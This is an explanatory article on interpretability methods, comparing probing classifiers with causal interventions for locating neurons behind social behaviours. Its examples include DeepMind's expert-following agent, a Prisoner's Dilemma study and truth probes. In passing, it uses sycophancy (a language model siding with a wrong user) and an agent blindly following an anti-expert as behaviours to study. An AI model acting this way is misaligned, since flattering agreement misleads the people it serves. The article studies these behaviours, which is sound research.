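# Finding the components responsible for a learned social behaviour in a neural network: probing and causal search

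## Components, social behaviours and how the behaviour is measured

Neural networks can learn social behaviours during training. A simulated agent can learn to follow a more skilled player, a language model can learn to side with a user who is wrong, and either can learn to cooperate with a partner. Finding the parts of a network that produce such a behaviour is a problem in mechanistic interpretability. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) describe this field as the attempt to explain how models produce a behaviour in terms of the functional roles of their components. Researchers use two main methods, which often identify different components. In probing, they train a small classifier on the network's internal activity to find out what information it contains. In causal search, they change parts of the network and observe the effect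 on its behaviour.

Researchers at DeepMind trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that it isn't given. At first, an expert player who knows the order is present, and the agent follows the expert from sphere to sphere. The expert disappears in the middle of the episode, and the agent goes on repeating the route. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues described this agent in a 2022 preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, and in the 2023 journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*. The agent's memory has 512 neurons, and the problem is to find which of them make it follow the expert.

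### Parts that a researcher can change

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple numerical units called neurons. The number a neuron takes on for a given input is its activation. Together, a layer's activations define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in this activation space is a weighted mixture of neurons, and it can carry information even when no single neuron carries much of it.

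The DeepMind agent has a recurrent memory, a layer whose activations at one time step feed back into it at the next, so what the agent saw earlier can affect what it does now. This layer receives distance readings from a simulated laser scanner and the reward from the previous step. It outputs 512 numbers, which Bhoopchand and colleagues call the belief, to the part of the network that chooses the movements.

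Most language models use a different design, the transformer. For each word or word fragment in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position in the text to another, for example from the sentence where a user gives an opinion to the point where the model's answer begins.

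Neurons, attention heads, layer outputs and directions in activation space are all components, because a researcher can change each of them on its own. Mueller and colleagues call them mediators because they lie on the causal path between input and output.

### Decodable, necessary, sufficient

"This neuron is responsible for following" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

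The weakest claim about a component is that some feature, such as the presence of the expert, can be read out of it. Researchers test this with a probe. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) defines a probe as a supervised model that learns the best mapping between a system's activations and a set of features defined independently of the system. The network stays frozen while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts the feature better than suitable controls do, the feature is decodable. The paper repeats a warning from neuroscience about "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder might recover an object's identity from activity in the retina, but this would not show that the retina recognises objects.

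The other two claims are causal, so testing them requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes a component's activation during a run and measures the effect on the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues start from the philosopher David Lewis's definition, in which an event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. The second condition roughly corresponds to necessity, and the first to sufficiency. A component is necessary if removing it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if restoring or inserting its activation produces the behaviour.

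Probing a neuron and setting it to zero can give different results. Suppose two neurons both have high activations whenever the expert is in view, and the part of the network that picks movements can use either. A probe will find the expert's presence in both. Setting one of them to zero changes almost nothing, because the network can still use the other, so neither is necessary on its own. Now suppose a third neuron has the same activation in every situation. No probe would select it, because it carries no information about the expert, yet setting it to zero could ruin the agent's steering.

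That last case also shows why necessity is weak evidence that a component is specific to following, since an agent that can no longer walk can no longer follow. One also has to show that removing the component leaves other abilities intact, such as getting round obstacles. Mueller and colleagues call this selectivity and list it among their criteria for a good causal explanation. Sufficiency is limited too, because it depends on the surroundings, so no activation can make the agent follow if there is neither an expert in view nor a route in memory.

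### The agent and its task

The simulation, GoalCycle3D, generates a new terrain for each task, then randomly places the spheres and chooses the cyclic order in which visiting them earns points. Players can follow the cycle in either direction. The first sphere a player enters always earns +1. After that, a correct sphere earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. After a mistake, the sphere the player has just entered is treated as its first. Re-entering the sphere it has just left earns nothing.

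With $n$ spheres there are $(n-1)!$ cyclic orders, and two of them earn points. A random guess is therefore right with probability $2/(n-1)!$, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. The expert is a scripted bot that has the correct order from the start.

During training, the expert switches between visible and hidden at random moments within an episode of 1,800 steps. Bhoopchand and colleagues call this expert dropout. It rewards memory, because an agent that can only follow the expert scores nothing while the expert is hidden. When the expert left after the first 900 steps, the agent trained with dropout kept scoring well for several more stretches of 900 steps, well past the length of any training episode. The agent trained without dropout could not keep going through even the first of those stretches.

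Alongside the reward, the training uses a second objective, the attention loss, which pushes the belief to contain the other player's current position. When Bhoopchand and colleagues compared agents in simple worlds, those trained without this loss scored zero. Because the training deliberately put information about the expert into those 512 neurons, finding it there is unsurprising and does not show which neurons the agent's movements depend on.

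### A score for cultural transmission

To search for causes one needs the behaviour as a number. The DeepMind team's number is the cultural transmission score, CT, which compares three runs of the same agent on a task that it has not met in training. $A_{\text{full}}$ is the agent's score with the expert there throughout, $A_{\text{half}}$ its score when the expert leaves halfway, and $A_{\text{solo}}$ its score with no expert at all. $E$ is the expert's own score. CT averages what the agent gains over its solo run in the other two runs, and expresses that average as a share of $E$:

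$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

For realistic numbers, the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* gives an average of 20.4 points for an expert bot going round the full cycle of a four-sphere game. Take $E = 20$ and five invented agents:

| Agent | $A_{\text{full}}$ | $A_{\text{half}}$ | $A_{\text{solo}}$ | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
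| Works out the order alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows, remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers, both imperfectly | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Never enters a sphere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are the team's reference points for reading the score. The second row, for instance, is $(20 + 10 - 0)/40 = 0.75$. The fourth row shows that CT does not distinguish well between perfect following and a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect recall, a weakness the 2022 preprint acknowledges. The last row shows why it is useful to check the raw scores too, since an agent that has mastered the task and one that does nothing both get a CT of zero.

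In one training run, in a small world with four spheres, CT rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. CT then fell back towards 0 while the agent's points kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by trial and error and no longer needed the expert. The team kept the agent they later analysed from reaching this last phase by making its tasks harder as training progressed.

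CT has a more basic limit for a causal search, because it counts points and an agent can follow an expert without earning any. Under the reward rules above, a lap round four spheres in a wrong order alternates correct and incorrect steps, so it nets zero. If the expert walked such laps, $E$ would be close to zero and the ratio would be meaningless, even if the agent copied every step.

### Following, whether or not it pays

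Two further tests measure following more directly. The first comes from research on social learning in animals, where half of the subjects watch one solution to a problem and half watch another that works equally well. GoalCycle3D allows the same test because both directions round the cycle earn the same reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues ran pairs of episodes in which the expert went round one way or the other, and counted how many of the agent's correctly completed cycles went in the expert's direction. Over 1,000 trials, all of them did. An agent that merely performed better in company, or that worked out the order alone, should match the expert about half the time, so this agent was taking the direction from the demonstration. However, the count excludes cycles that the agent did not complete correctly.

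The second test examines what the agent does when the expert bot is wrong. The 2022 preprint shows the agent's path in single episodes under four conditions. With no bot, the agent could not solve the task. When the bot went the right way for 900 steps and then a wrong way, the agent kept following it. When the bot left after a correct demonstration, the agent repeated the correct route, and when it left after an incorrect one, the agent repeated the incorrect route. These individual trajectories show that such behaviour can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

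Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired the same agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always visits the spheres in an incorrect order. The agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, even though its past reward is one of its inputs. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Bhoopchand and colleagues do not find this surprising, given that the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. The result is useful here because it distinguishes following from doing the task well.

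By contrast, when Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing coherent. If intervening on a neuron stops the agent from following and makes it behave like this, the neuron probably serves navigation or perception in general. If the agent stops following but still moves about competently and visits the spheres in some other order, the neuron is a much better candidate for following in particular.

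"Following from memory" could mean that the agent remembers a path across the terrain or an order of colours. The DeepMind team did not establish which, and to find out they suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves. The two kinds of memory might well depend on different neurons.

### Matched pairs

The direction test is an example of a matched pair, two situations that differ only in the social fact under study. The difference in behaviour between them is the total effect of that fact, and a causal search tries to find the components through which the effect passes. Mueller and colleagues give the standard measure for a single component $V$, its indirect effect:

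$$\mathrm{IE} = m(V = v \mid x) - m(\mathrm{do}(V = v') \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is one situation of the pair, $m$ is the number that measures the behaviour, and $v$ is the component's activation without intervention. The "do" marks a second run on the same $x$ in which the researcher sets the activation to $v'$, for instance its value in the other situation.

Suppose a language model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.70 when the user has said they believe it, and 0.20 when the user has stated no belief. The total effect of the stated belief is 0.50. The researcher then reruns the prompt that states the belief, but replaces one attention head's activation with its activation from the other prompt, and the probability falls to 0.55. The indirect effect of that head is 0.15. The indirect effects of individual components need not add up to the total effect, because components can compensate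 for one another.

Siding with the user in this way is called sycophancy. The example compares a prompt that states the user's opinion with one that leaves it out. Deleting the opinion also shortens the prompt and removes every mention of the answer, so a head that responds to either of those changes will look like a component of the social behaviour. A cleaner comparison keeps the sentence and changes which answer the user favours. The same problem arises with the expert bot, because removing it also takes a moving object out of the agent's view. Reversing the bot's direction keeps that object in place.

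For cooperation, the social fact is usually what the partner has done so far. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, built 50 pairs of prompts for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each prompt contained an invented history of 5 to 24 rounds. In one prompt of each pair, both players had defected repeatedly, and in the other, the opponent had kept cooperating. They gave the prompts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, and measured the probability of "Cooperate" as the next word, counting only the two words for the actions.

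### A label for the situation and a label for the behaviour

A probe needs a label for each example it learns from. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos first used the history as the label, and their probe told the two kinds of prompt apart with an accuracy of 1.000 at every layer. They note that this was inevitable because the histories were completely uniform. The model's own choice was the other candidate label, but a probe could not learn from it because "Defect" was the more probable action on all 100 prompts. The perfect accuracy in decoding the partner's past actions therefore gave no information about where the model's choice was decodable. An earlier version of their paper had reported an apparent signal for the choice, but this turned out to come from pooling data from two versions of the code. The probability of "Defect" is a more useful measure here than a yes-or-no label, because its mean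 was 0.607, which leaves plenty of room for an intervention to raise or lower it.

The imitation agent raises the same issue in a less obvious form. "The expert is present" describes the world. "The agent follows" describes what the agent does, and one could score it by checking whether each sphere that the agent enters is the next one in the demonstrated order. Crossing the two labels gives four cases:

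| Case | Expert is present | Agent follows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent copies an expert it can see | yes | yes |
| Agent ignores an expert it can see | yes | no |
| Agent repeats the route after the expert has gone | no | yes |
| Agent is alone and has seen no demonstration | no | no |

If the data contain only the first and last cases, the labels coincide, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Adding a few examples of the middle cases does not help much. If 1,000 time steps include 450 in each of the first and last cases and 50 in each of the middle ones, a neuron that perfectly encodes only the expert's presence still predicts following with 90 per cent accuracy. With 250 steps in each case, its accuracy drops to chance, which is 50 per cent.

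Expert dropout provides many examples of the third case. The DeepMind team trained its own probe on the label "expert present", and the neurons it identified change sharply when the expert vanishes, even though the agent can continue along the route. Neurons that track the expert's presence should behave this way. The agent probably doesn't need those neurons to stay in their "expert present" state to follow the route from memory, but it is still unknown whether they matter while the expert is in view.

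The second case is much harder to find. In the last phase of the small training run, the agent solves the task without needing the expert, but its weights have changed since the phase when it followed, so a neuron may no longer have the same role. The agent that the team analysed follows an expert even when doing so loses it points. To remedy such blind imitation, Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a mixture of reliable and unreliable experts, so that an agent learns whom to copy. This would also produce a single network that sometimes follows an expert it can see and sometimes does not, which is necessary for a probe for following.

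## How a probe finds neurons that carry social information

To fit a probe for the expert's presence, a researcher lets the trained agent play a few hundred episodes without changing its weights. At every time step, they save the agent's activations and a label, which is 1 if the expert is there and 0 if it isn't. They then use ordinary statistics to fit the probe to the saved data.

### Fitting the classifier

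Let $h_{t,i}$ be the activation of neuron $i$ at time step $t$, and $y_t$ the label. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products together with a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability $p_t$ that the expert is present:

$$p_t = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i h_{t,i}\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The fitting procedure looks for the weights that minimise the average over the training steps of the loss

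$$L_t = -y_t \log p_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)$$

This loss is near zero when the probe gives the right answer a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Researchers often add a penalty proportional to $\sum_i w_i^2$, which discourages large weights that fit quirks of the sample.

A probe's accuracy should be measured on episodes that were not used to fit it. Consecutive time steps are nearly identical, because the agent moves only a little between them. Suppose a researcher shuffles all the time steps, then puts 70 per cent in a training set and 30 per cent in a test set. The chance that a test step has at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set is $1 - 0.3^2$, or 91 per cent. The probe can then do well on the test by recognising particular episodes. Splitting the data by whole episodes prevents this.

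A large number of time steps gives only limited protection against overfitting, because consecutive steps usually share a label. If the expert leaves once in each of 200 episodes of 1,800 steps, there are 360,000 examples but only 400 stretches over which the label stays the same. A linear probe on 512 neurons has enough free weights to fit almost any labelling of 400 points. If the activations barely changed within a stretch, the probe could get every label right just by telling the stretches apart. In practice the activations change as the agent moves, which reduces this risk, but slowly varying neurons can still let the probe overfit.

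### Ranking the neurons

Weights can be compared directly only if the neurons' activations are on the same scale. A weight of 10 on a neuron whose activation has a standard deviation of 0.01 typically moves the sum by 0.1, while a weight of 1 on a neuron with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves it by 0.5. Ranking neurons by $|w_i| s_i$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of neuron $i$'s activation, corrects for differences in scale.

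The ranking can still mislead when neurons duplicate each other. If four neurons are exact copies, the penalty on squared weights is smallest when the weight is split equally among them, so each gets a quarter of the weight that one would get alone. A feature copied across many neurons can then look as if none of them carries much of it.

A probe can also make the opposite error and give a large weight to a neuron that carries no information about the expert. Suppose one neuron's activation is the sum of a signal for the expert and the agent's own speed, and another's is the speed alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the probe gives both neurons weights of the same size. Fitting a separate probe to each neuron reveals both errors, since each of the four copies would do well on its own and the speed neuron would do no better than chance.

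### What to compare the accuracy with

Chance accuracy can be higher than 50 per cent. Suppose the expert is present at the start and leaves at a time drawn uniformly from the whole episode. A classifier that uses only the time step, predicting "present" in the first half and "absent" in the second, is right 75 per cent of the time. A neuron that only counts time steps would do as well.

Three other controls test for less obvious explanations for high accuracy. In the random-label control, the researcher tosses a coin for each stretch of an episode, gives every time step in that stretch the resulting label, and refits the probe. These labels correspond to nothing in the world, so accuracy above 50 per cent on the test set means that the probe is recognising stretches from its training data. Tossing a coin for every time step would make this control too easy to pass, because neighbouring steps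 would no longer share a label.

Another control uses an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Random layers preserve much of their input, so a probe can often read features from them. If a probe reads the expert's presence from the untrained network just as well, training did not put the information there. Both networks should receive the same recorded observations, because an untrained agent acting on its own would move differently and see different things.

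A probe on the raw input tests whether the feature is already readable before the network processes it. This control would be hard to beat for the imitation agent. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes the laser scanner as a grid of 14 by 14 rays, each of which returns the type of object it hits, including another player's body. When the expert drops out, no ray can hit it. The sum of the 196 "player" entries is therefore positive only if the expert is present, and a linear probe can compute that sum.

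The sum fails when the expert is present but no ray hits it. The expert may be behind an obstacle or in a gap between rays, which are about 26 degrees apart horizontally, or about 4.5 metres apart at a distance of ten metres. On those time steps, a network with memory can do better than its current input allows, because it may have detected the expert a moment earlier. Comparing the two probes on only those steps would show whether the agent keeps track of the expert or just passes on the scanner's current readings.

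### The social neurons of the imitation agent

The DeepMind team ran each trained agent for 200 episodes, varying the goal and when the expert dropped out. At every time step they recorded the 512 numbers in the agent's belief and whether the expert was present. They then shuffled the data and used 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. They do not say whether they split the data by episode, so neighbouring time steps may have been divided between the training and test sets.

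Their classifier adds an attention map to the linear probe above, which gives each of the 512 neurons a weight for its relative importance. This map is unrelated to the attention heads of a transformer and to the attention loss used to train the agent. The classifier multiplies each activation by its attention weight, and a linear layer turns the results into two scores, one for "present" and one for "absent". In the supplement to the journal article, Bhoopchand and colleagues call a neuron social if its attention weight is above 0.05. The article's main text uses the term only for the neuron with the largest weight.

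They treat the attention weights as shares of a total, and the selected neurons account for more than 90 per cent of it. An equal share would be 1/512, or about 0.002, so the cutoff of 0.05 is about 25 times that. If the shares add up to 1, at most 19 neurons can exceed the cutoff. The plots of the ordered weights show a wide gap between the selected neurons and the rest, which is why the team calls the cutoff deliberately loose. A somewhat higher or lower cutoff would have selected the same neurons.

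This concentration also makes the possible leak between training and test data less worrying, because a classifier that relies on fewer than 20 neurons has too few adjustable weights to memorise hundreds of stretches. The sharp change in the social neurons when the expert drops out is further evidence, since a neuron that merely counted time steps would not show it. However, the team plotted this change for only one randomly chosen episode per agent.

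### Three agents compared

The team applied the probe to three agents. The first had trained with expert dropout and the attention loss in worlds of a fixed, small size. The second, the agent from the previous section, had also trained with both, but on tasks of growing difficulty. The third had trained with expert dropout but without the attention loss. The classifier was highly accurate for the first two agents and found social neurons in both. For the third, its accuracy was low and no neuron passed the cutoff.

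The low accuracy is the more informative of these two results for the third agent. If a feature were spread evenly over 30 neurons, each would get an attention weight of about 0.033 and none would pass the threshold, but the classifier could still decode the feature accurately.

Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that the attention loss is at least partly responsible for the social representations. This is reasonable, but the agents differ in behaviour as well as training. The agent trained without the attention loss ignores the expert and scores zero. When an agent doesn't stay near the expert, the expert is more often behind an obstacle or between two rays, so less information about it reaches the agent's memory. Feeding all three networks the same recorded observations would separate the two explanations.

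The attention loss is zero whenever the agent is alone, so it never directly rewards the network for representing that the expert has gone. A probe cannot show whether a social neuron that switches cleanly between two states is a by-product of storing the expert's position, which the loss does reward, or whether the agent's training favoured it because it helps the agent choose its movements.

### The attention weight is only half of a neuron's weight

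Written as a formula, the classifier answers "present" when this sum is positive:

$$c + \sum_{i=1}^{512} a_i v_i h_{t,i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention weight of neuron $i$, $v_i$ is its linear-layer weight for "present" minus its weight for "absent", and $c$ is a constant. Neuron $i$'s contribution depends on the product $a_i v_i$, but the team selected neurons by $a_i$ alone.

Two neurons, A and B, might have the same standard deviation but different weights. If A has an attention weight of 0.60 and a linear weight of 1, and B has an attention weight of 0.04 and a linear weight of 20, their products are 0.60 and 0.80. B matters more to the classifier, but only A passes the cutoff on attention weight. The predictions also don't determine how each product is split between the two weights. Halving one neuron's attention weight and doubling its linear weight leaves the prediction at every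 time step unchanged, provided the other neurons' attention weights rise to keep the total at 1 and their linear weights fall to keep their products the same.

Training such classifiers by gradient descent, the standard method, makes a case like B less likely. The rate at which $v_i$ changes is proportional to $a_i$, and the rate at which $a_i$ changes depends on $v_i$. The two therefore tend to grow together, and a neuron with a tiny attention weight only slowly develops a large linear weight. A case like B is still possible, and ranking the neurons by $|a_i v_i| s_i$ would check for it directly.

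### What the "causal interventions" tested

The team did run a different check, which goes some way towards answering this objection. They kept the trained classifier as it was and replaced some of the activations in the test set with random numbers, drawn for each neuron from a normal distribution resembling its original one. They called two of these replacements causal interventions and used a third as a baseline:

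| Selected neurons | All other neurons | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| recorded | recorded | how well the classifier normally does |
| random | recorded | how well it does without the selected neurons |
| recorded | random | how well it does with the selected neurons alone |
| random | random | how well it does with no information |

For the two agents with social neurons, the team reports in the preprint that these neurons help maintain the prediction and reliably predict the expert's presence on their own. If the classifier had depended heavily on a neuron like B, randomising every neuron outside the selection would have made it less accurate. The result therefore supports the selection, despite the cutoff's weakness.

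However, the experiments changed saved activations and measured the classifier's accuracy. The agent was not running, so its movements could not change. In the previous section's terms, the social neurons are sufficient for the classifier, and removing them harms it. Neither finding is evidence about whether the agent needs these neurons to follow the expert.

The rest of the belief may also carry the information, since the tests do not rule this out. The classifier had learned to rely on the selected neurons, and the team did not retrain it after randomising them. If 50 other neurons also encoded whether the expert was present, a classifier that gave them almost no weight would still fail. Removing the selected neurons from the data and fitting a new probe to the rest would test this.

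The team repeated the analysis with ten random initialisations and got small error bars. In the preprint, they took this as a sign of consensus on which neurons are social and "how impactful they are on task performance", but the figure shows only the classifier's performance. The caption in the journal version drops that phrase and claims agreement only on which neurons encode social information. Similar accuracies don't establish this either, because ten runs could score alike while selecting different neurons. A list of the neurons selected in each run would show whether the runs agree.

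The journal article and its supplement report no experiment in which the team changed these neurons while the agent was playing. Such an experiment would overwrite the social neurons at each time step, before the belief reaches the part of the network that chooses movements, and record which spheres the agent enters. The random numbers from the classifier test would be a poor choice because they can include values the neurons rarely take. For example, a neuron that jumps between −0.8 and 0.8 and spends equal time at each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. About 38 per cent of draws from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation lie between −0.4 and 0.4, where the neuron hardly ever is. If the agent then entered the wrong spheres, the cause might be the unusual values rather than the missing information about the expert. Using values recorded at other moments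 would avoid this problem for each neuron considered individually.

The probe shows that, in agents trained with the attention loss, a linear classifier can detect the expert's presence from a small group of neurons. These neurons are therefore good candidates for an intervention, and testing at most 19 neurons is much faster than testing 512.

### A neuron found without a probe

The team found another interpretable neuron by looking at how much each activation varied over an episode. The activation of neuron 123 of the 512, which they call the goal neuron, rises when the agent enters a sphere, stays high while the agent is inside, and drops as it leaves. This happens regardless of whether the expert is present or the agent earns a reward. The team hypothesizes that the neuron anticipates reward.

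The expert's presence seems to affect the size of the spikes. In the episodes the preprint shows, entering a wrong sphere produced a smaller spike when the agent was alone, but not when the expert was with it. These are single episodes, so the pattern may not hold in general. If it does, a neuron whose main role is not social also responds to the expert's presence, and a probe that looks for the few neurons that best predict whether the expert is present could easily miss that neuron.

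## Why a decodable feature may not drive the behaviour

A probe can detect whether the expert is present from fewer than 20 of the imitation agent's neurons, but the agent might not use any of those neurons to choose its movements. This can happen in four ways. The probe may rely on an unused copy of the information, or on a record that the network makes after the decision. It may rely on something that merely correlates with the expert's presence. Or it may find the information along one direction in activation space while the policy, the part of the network that chooses actions, uses another.

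### An unused copy

Even an excellent probe can select a neuron that has no effect on the behaviour. Suppose the expert is present half the time, and write its presence as 1 and absence as 0. Neuron A's activation is this number plus random noise with standard deviation 0.5, and the agent follows whenever A exceeds 0.5. Neuron B's activation is the same number plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.1, but no other part of the network takes B as an input.

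When the expert is present, A exceeds 0.5 unless its noise falls more than one standard deviation below zero, so the agent follows 84 per cent of the time. When the expert is absent, A exceeds 0.5 only if the noise is more than one standard deviation above zero, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

With normally distributed noise, the best linear probe weights each neuron by the difference between its average activations in the two situations, divided by the variance of its noise. The difference is 1 for both neurons, so A gets a weight of $1/0.5^2 = 4$ and B gets $1/0.1^2 = 100$. Correcting for scale by multiplying each weight by the overall standard deviation of the neuron's activations, about 0.71 for A and 0.51 for B, barely helps, giving A a score of 2.8 and B a score of 51. Probing the neurons separately also favours B, since a probe on A is right 84 per cent of the time and a probe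 on B is almost never wrong.

Now suppose a researcher replaces one neuron's activation with its value from a randomly chosen moment:

| Intervention | Agent follows when expert is present | Agent follows when expert is absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% |
| Randomise B | 84% | 16% |
| Randomise A | 50% | 50% |

The expert is present at half of the randomly chosen moments, so randomising A makes following equally likely in both situations. The expert influences the agent only through A, not B. The probe relies more on B because B is less noisy, and the probe's training data doesn't depend on which neuron the agent uses.

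Real networks contain information that their task doesn't require. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained networks on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so knowing it could not have helped. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activations. An unused copy of the expert's position is even more plausible in the imitation agent, because the attention loss rewards storing that position whether or not the policy uses it.

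### A record made after the decision

A neuron can reflect a decision to follow without contributing to it. Suppose the agent turns towards the expert. At the next time step, its laser scanner detects the expert straight ahead, and its memory stores that reading. The stored reading would be very useful for predicting the label "agent follows" with a probe, because an agent that follows usually has the expert in front of it. Overwriting the reading can't undo the turn, although it might affect later movements, since the memory feeds back into itself.

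One precaution is to predict each turn from activations saved, say, ten steps earlier. Such a probe can't use a record of the turn itself, but it can still use a record of earlier following, because an agent that has followed for the last hundred steps will probably continue. The most informative moments are therefore when the agent starts or stops following.

Activations can also contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never use, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. For instance, the activations in a language model's last layers might still encode the user's opinion after earlier layers have adjusted the answer to it.

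### Something that accompanies the social fact

If the expert is the only thing that moves in the recordings, a neuron that detects any movement may predict the expert's presence as well as a neuron specific to experts would. Including another moving object, such as a rolling ball, would help tell the two apart. Barez and colleagues give an example from language, where word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may partly be detecting how common a word is.

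Intervening on a movement-detecting neuron doesn't necessarily reveal that it has been mistaken for an expert detector. The agent may have learned to follow anything that moves, in which case it uses the neuron, and removing the neuron's information would stop it from following. A researcher could correctly conclude that the neuron is necessary for following and still be wrong about what it detects.

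### A direction that the policy does not use

Many interventions push the activations along a probe's direction instead of changing single neurons. Suppose the policy depends on the activations $h$ through a linear readout $r \cdot h$, a weighted sum with the weights in $r$. A researcher scales the probe's weight vector $w$ to length 1 and moves the activations a distance $a$ along it. The readout changes by

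$$r \cdot (h + a w) - r \cdot h = a\,(r \cdot w)$$

This expression depends on $r \cdot w$, which is the length of $r$ times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and not on the probe's accuracy. If the directions are at right angles, the readout doesn't change, however large $a$ is.

In the two-neuron example, the policy's readout uses only A, so $r = (1, 0)$. Scaling the probe's weights of 4 and 100 to length 1 gives $w = (0.04, 0.999)$, so $r \cdot w$ is 0.04. Raising A by 1, the average difference between an absent and a present expert, would require $a = 25$. That would also raise B by about 25, or 250 times the standard deviation of its noise. This is harmless here because nothing uses B, but in a real network such an extreme value would probably disrupt something else.

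Large networks have many pairs of directions that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine with magnitude about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. A probe's direction isn't random, but it may not be close to the one the policy uses, even if the probe is accurate.

How a researcher fits the probe can make the mismatch worse. Ordinary least squares, the standard method without a penalty, minimises the squared prediction error. If two directions are uncorrelated, it gives each a weight of $c/v$, where $v$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is their covariance with the label. Suppose the policy uses a direction with $v = 1$ and $c = 0.25$, but does not use another direction that hardly varies, with $v = 0.0001$. In a sample of 400 independent examples, the unused direction could easily have a chance correlation of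 0.05 with the label, giving $c = 0.00025$.

The weights are then 0.25 for the used direction and 2.5 for the unused one. The probe's predictions still come mostly from the used direction, because the activations vary so little along the other. But the weight vector points almost entirely along the unused direction, and its cosine with the used one is 0.1. Adding this vector to the activations therefore mostly moves them along a direction the policy does not use.

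Ridge regression adds a penalty on squared weights, which changes each weight to $c/(v + \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the weights become 0.248 and 0.025, and the cosine with the direction the network uses rises to 0.995. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares both kinds of probe with distributed alignment search, a method that finds a direction by optimising the results of interventions. Ridge probes whose penalty was chosen using interventions were largely faithful, meaning that the network used their directions. They pointed in directions of high variance and aligned closely with the directions found by distributed alignment search. If an attempt to steer a network with a probe fails, the cause may therefore be a poorly chosen penalty, even if the network uses the feature.

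### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the parts of a probe's direction that affect a language model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements. They measured its behaviour as the score for "True" minus the score for "False", and counted an answer as flipped when an intervention changed the sign of this difference. Their probe was a direction in layer 20. Given one true and one false statement, it ranked them correctly 98 per cent of the time.

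To break this direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary here had 16,384 directions, which researchers call features. If $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction, the probe's output is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

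Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how well a feature aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's behaviour, which estimates how much a tiny change in the feature would affect the answer. The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Random choice would give 0.02 and 2.4 on average, so the overlap is far above chance but still small.

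They then removed sets of features by subtracting each $f_i d_i$ from the activations. Features that ranked highly on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on the size of the set. Features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and random features flipped 1 per cent. The gap narrowed when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, to 12.2 per cent for shared features against 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones. A further comparison used sets of 16 features:

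| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a learned sparse mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so a general breakdown does not explain these flips. The size of the disturbance does not explain them either, because removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe took away more of the activation vector's length than removing the shared features did (13.9 per cent compared with 5.7 per cent) but flipped half as many answers.

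The learned sparse mask gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1. Tiwari and colleagues optimised these weights so that the weighted features reproduced the probe's output, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. Unlike the alignment ranking, the mask accounts for how active each feature is. A feature can align perfectly with the probe but contribute almost nothing because it is rarely active. Only 3 of the mask's 16 features were among the 16 most aligned. The mask flipped nearly three times as many answers as the 16 most aligned features did, even though it was trained to reproduce the probe's output rather than the model's answers.

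The paper's title makes a broader claim than the experiment supports. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1 per cent of the answers, so this decodable direction does influence the behaviour. The mask's 16 features had almost as large an effect. But the attempt to find the important features from their alignment alone failed.
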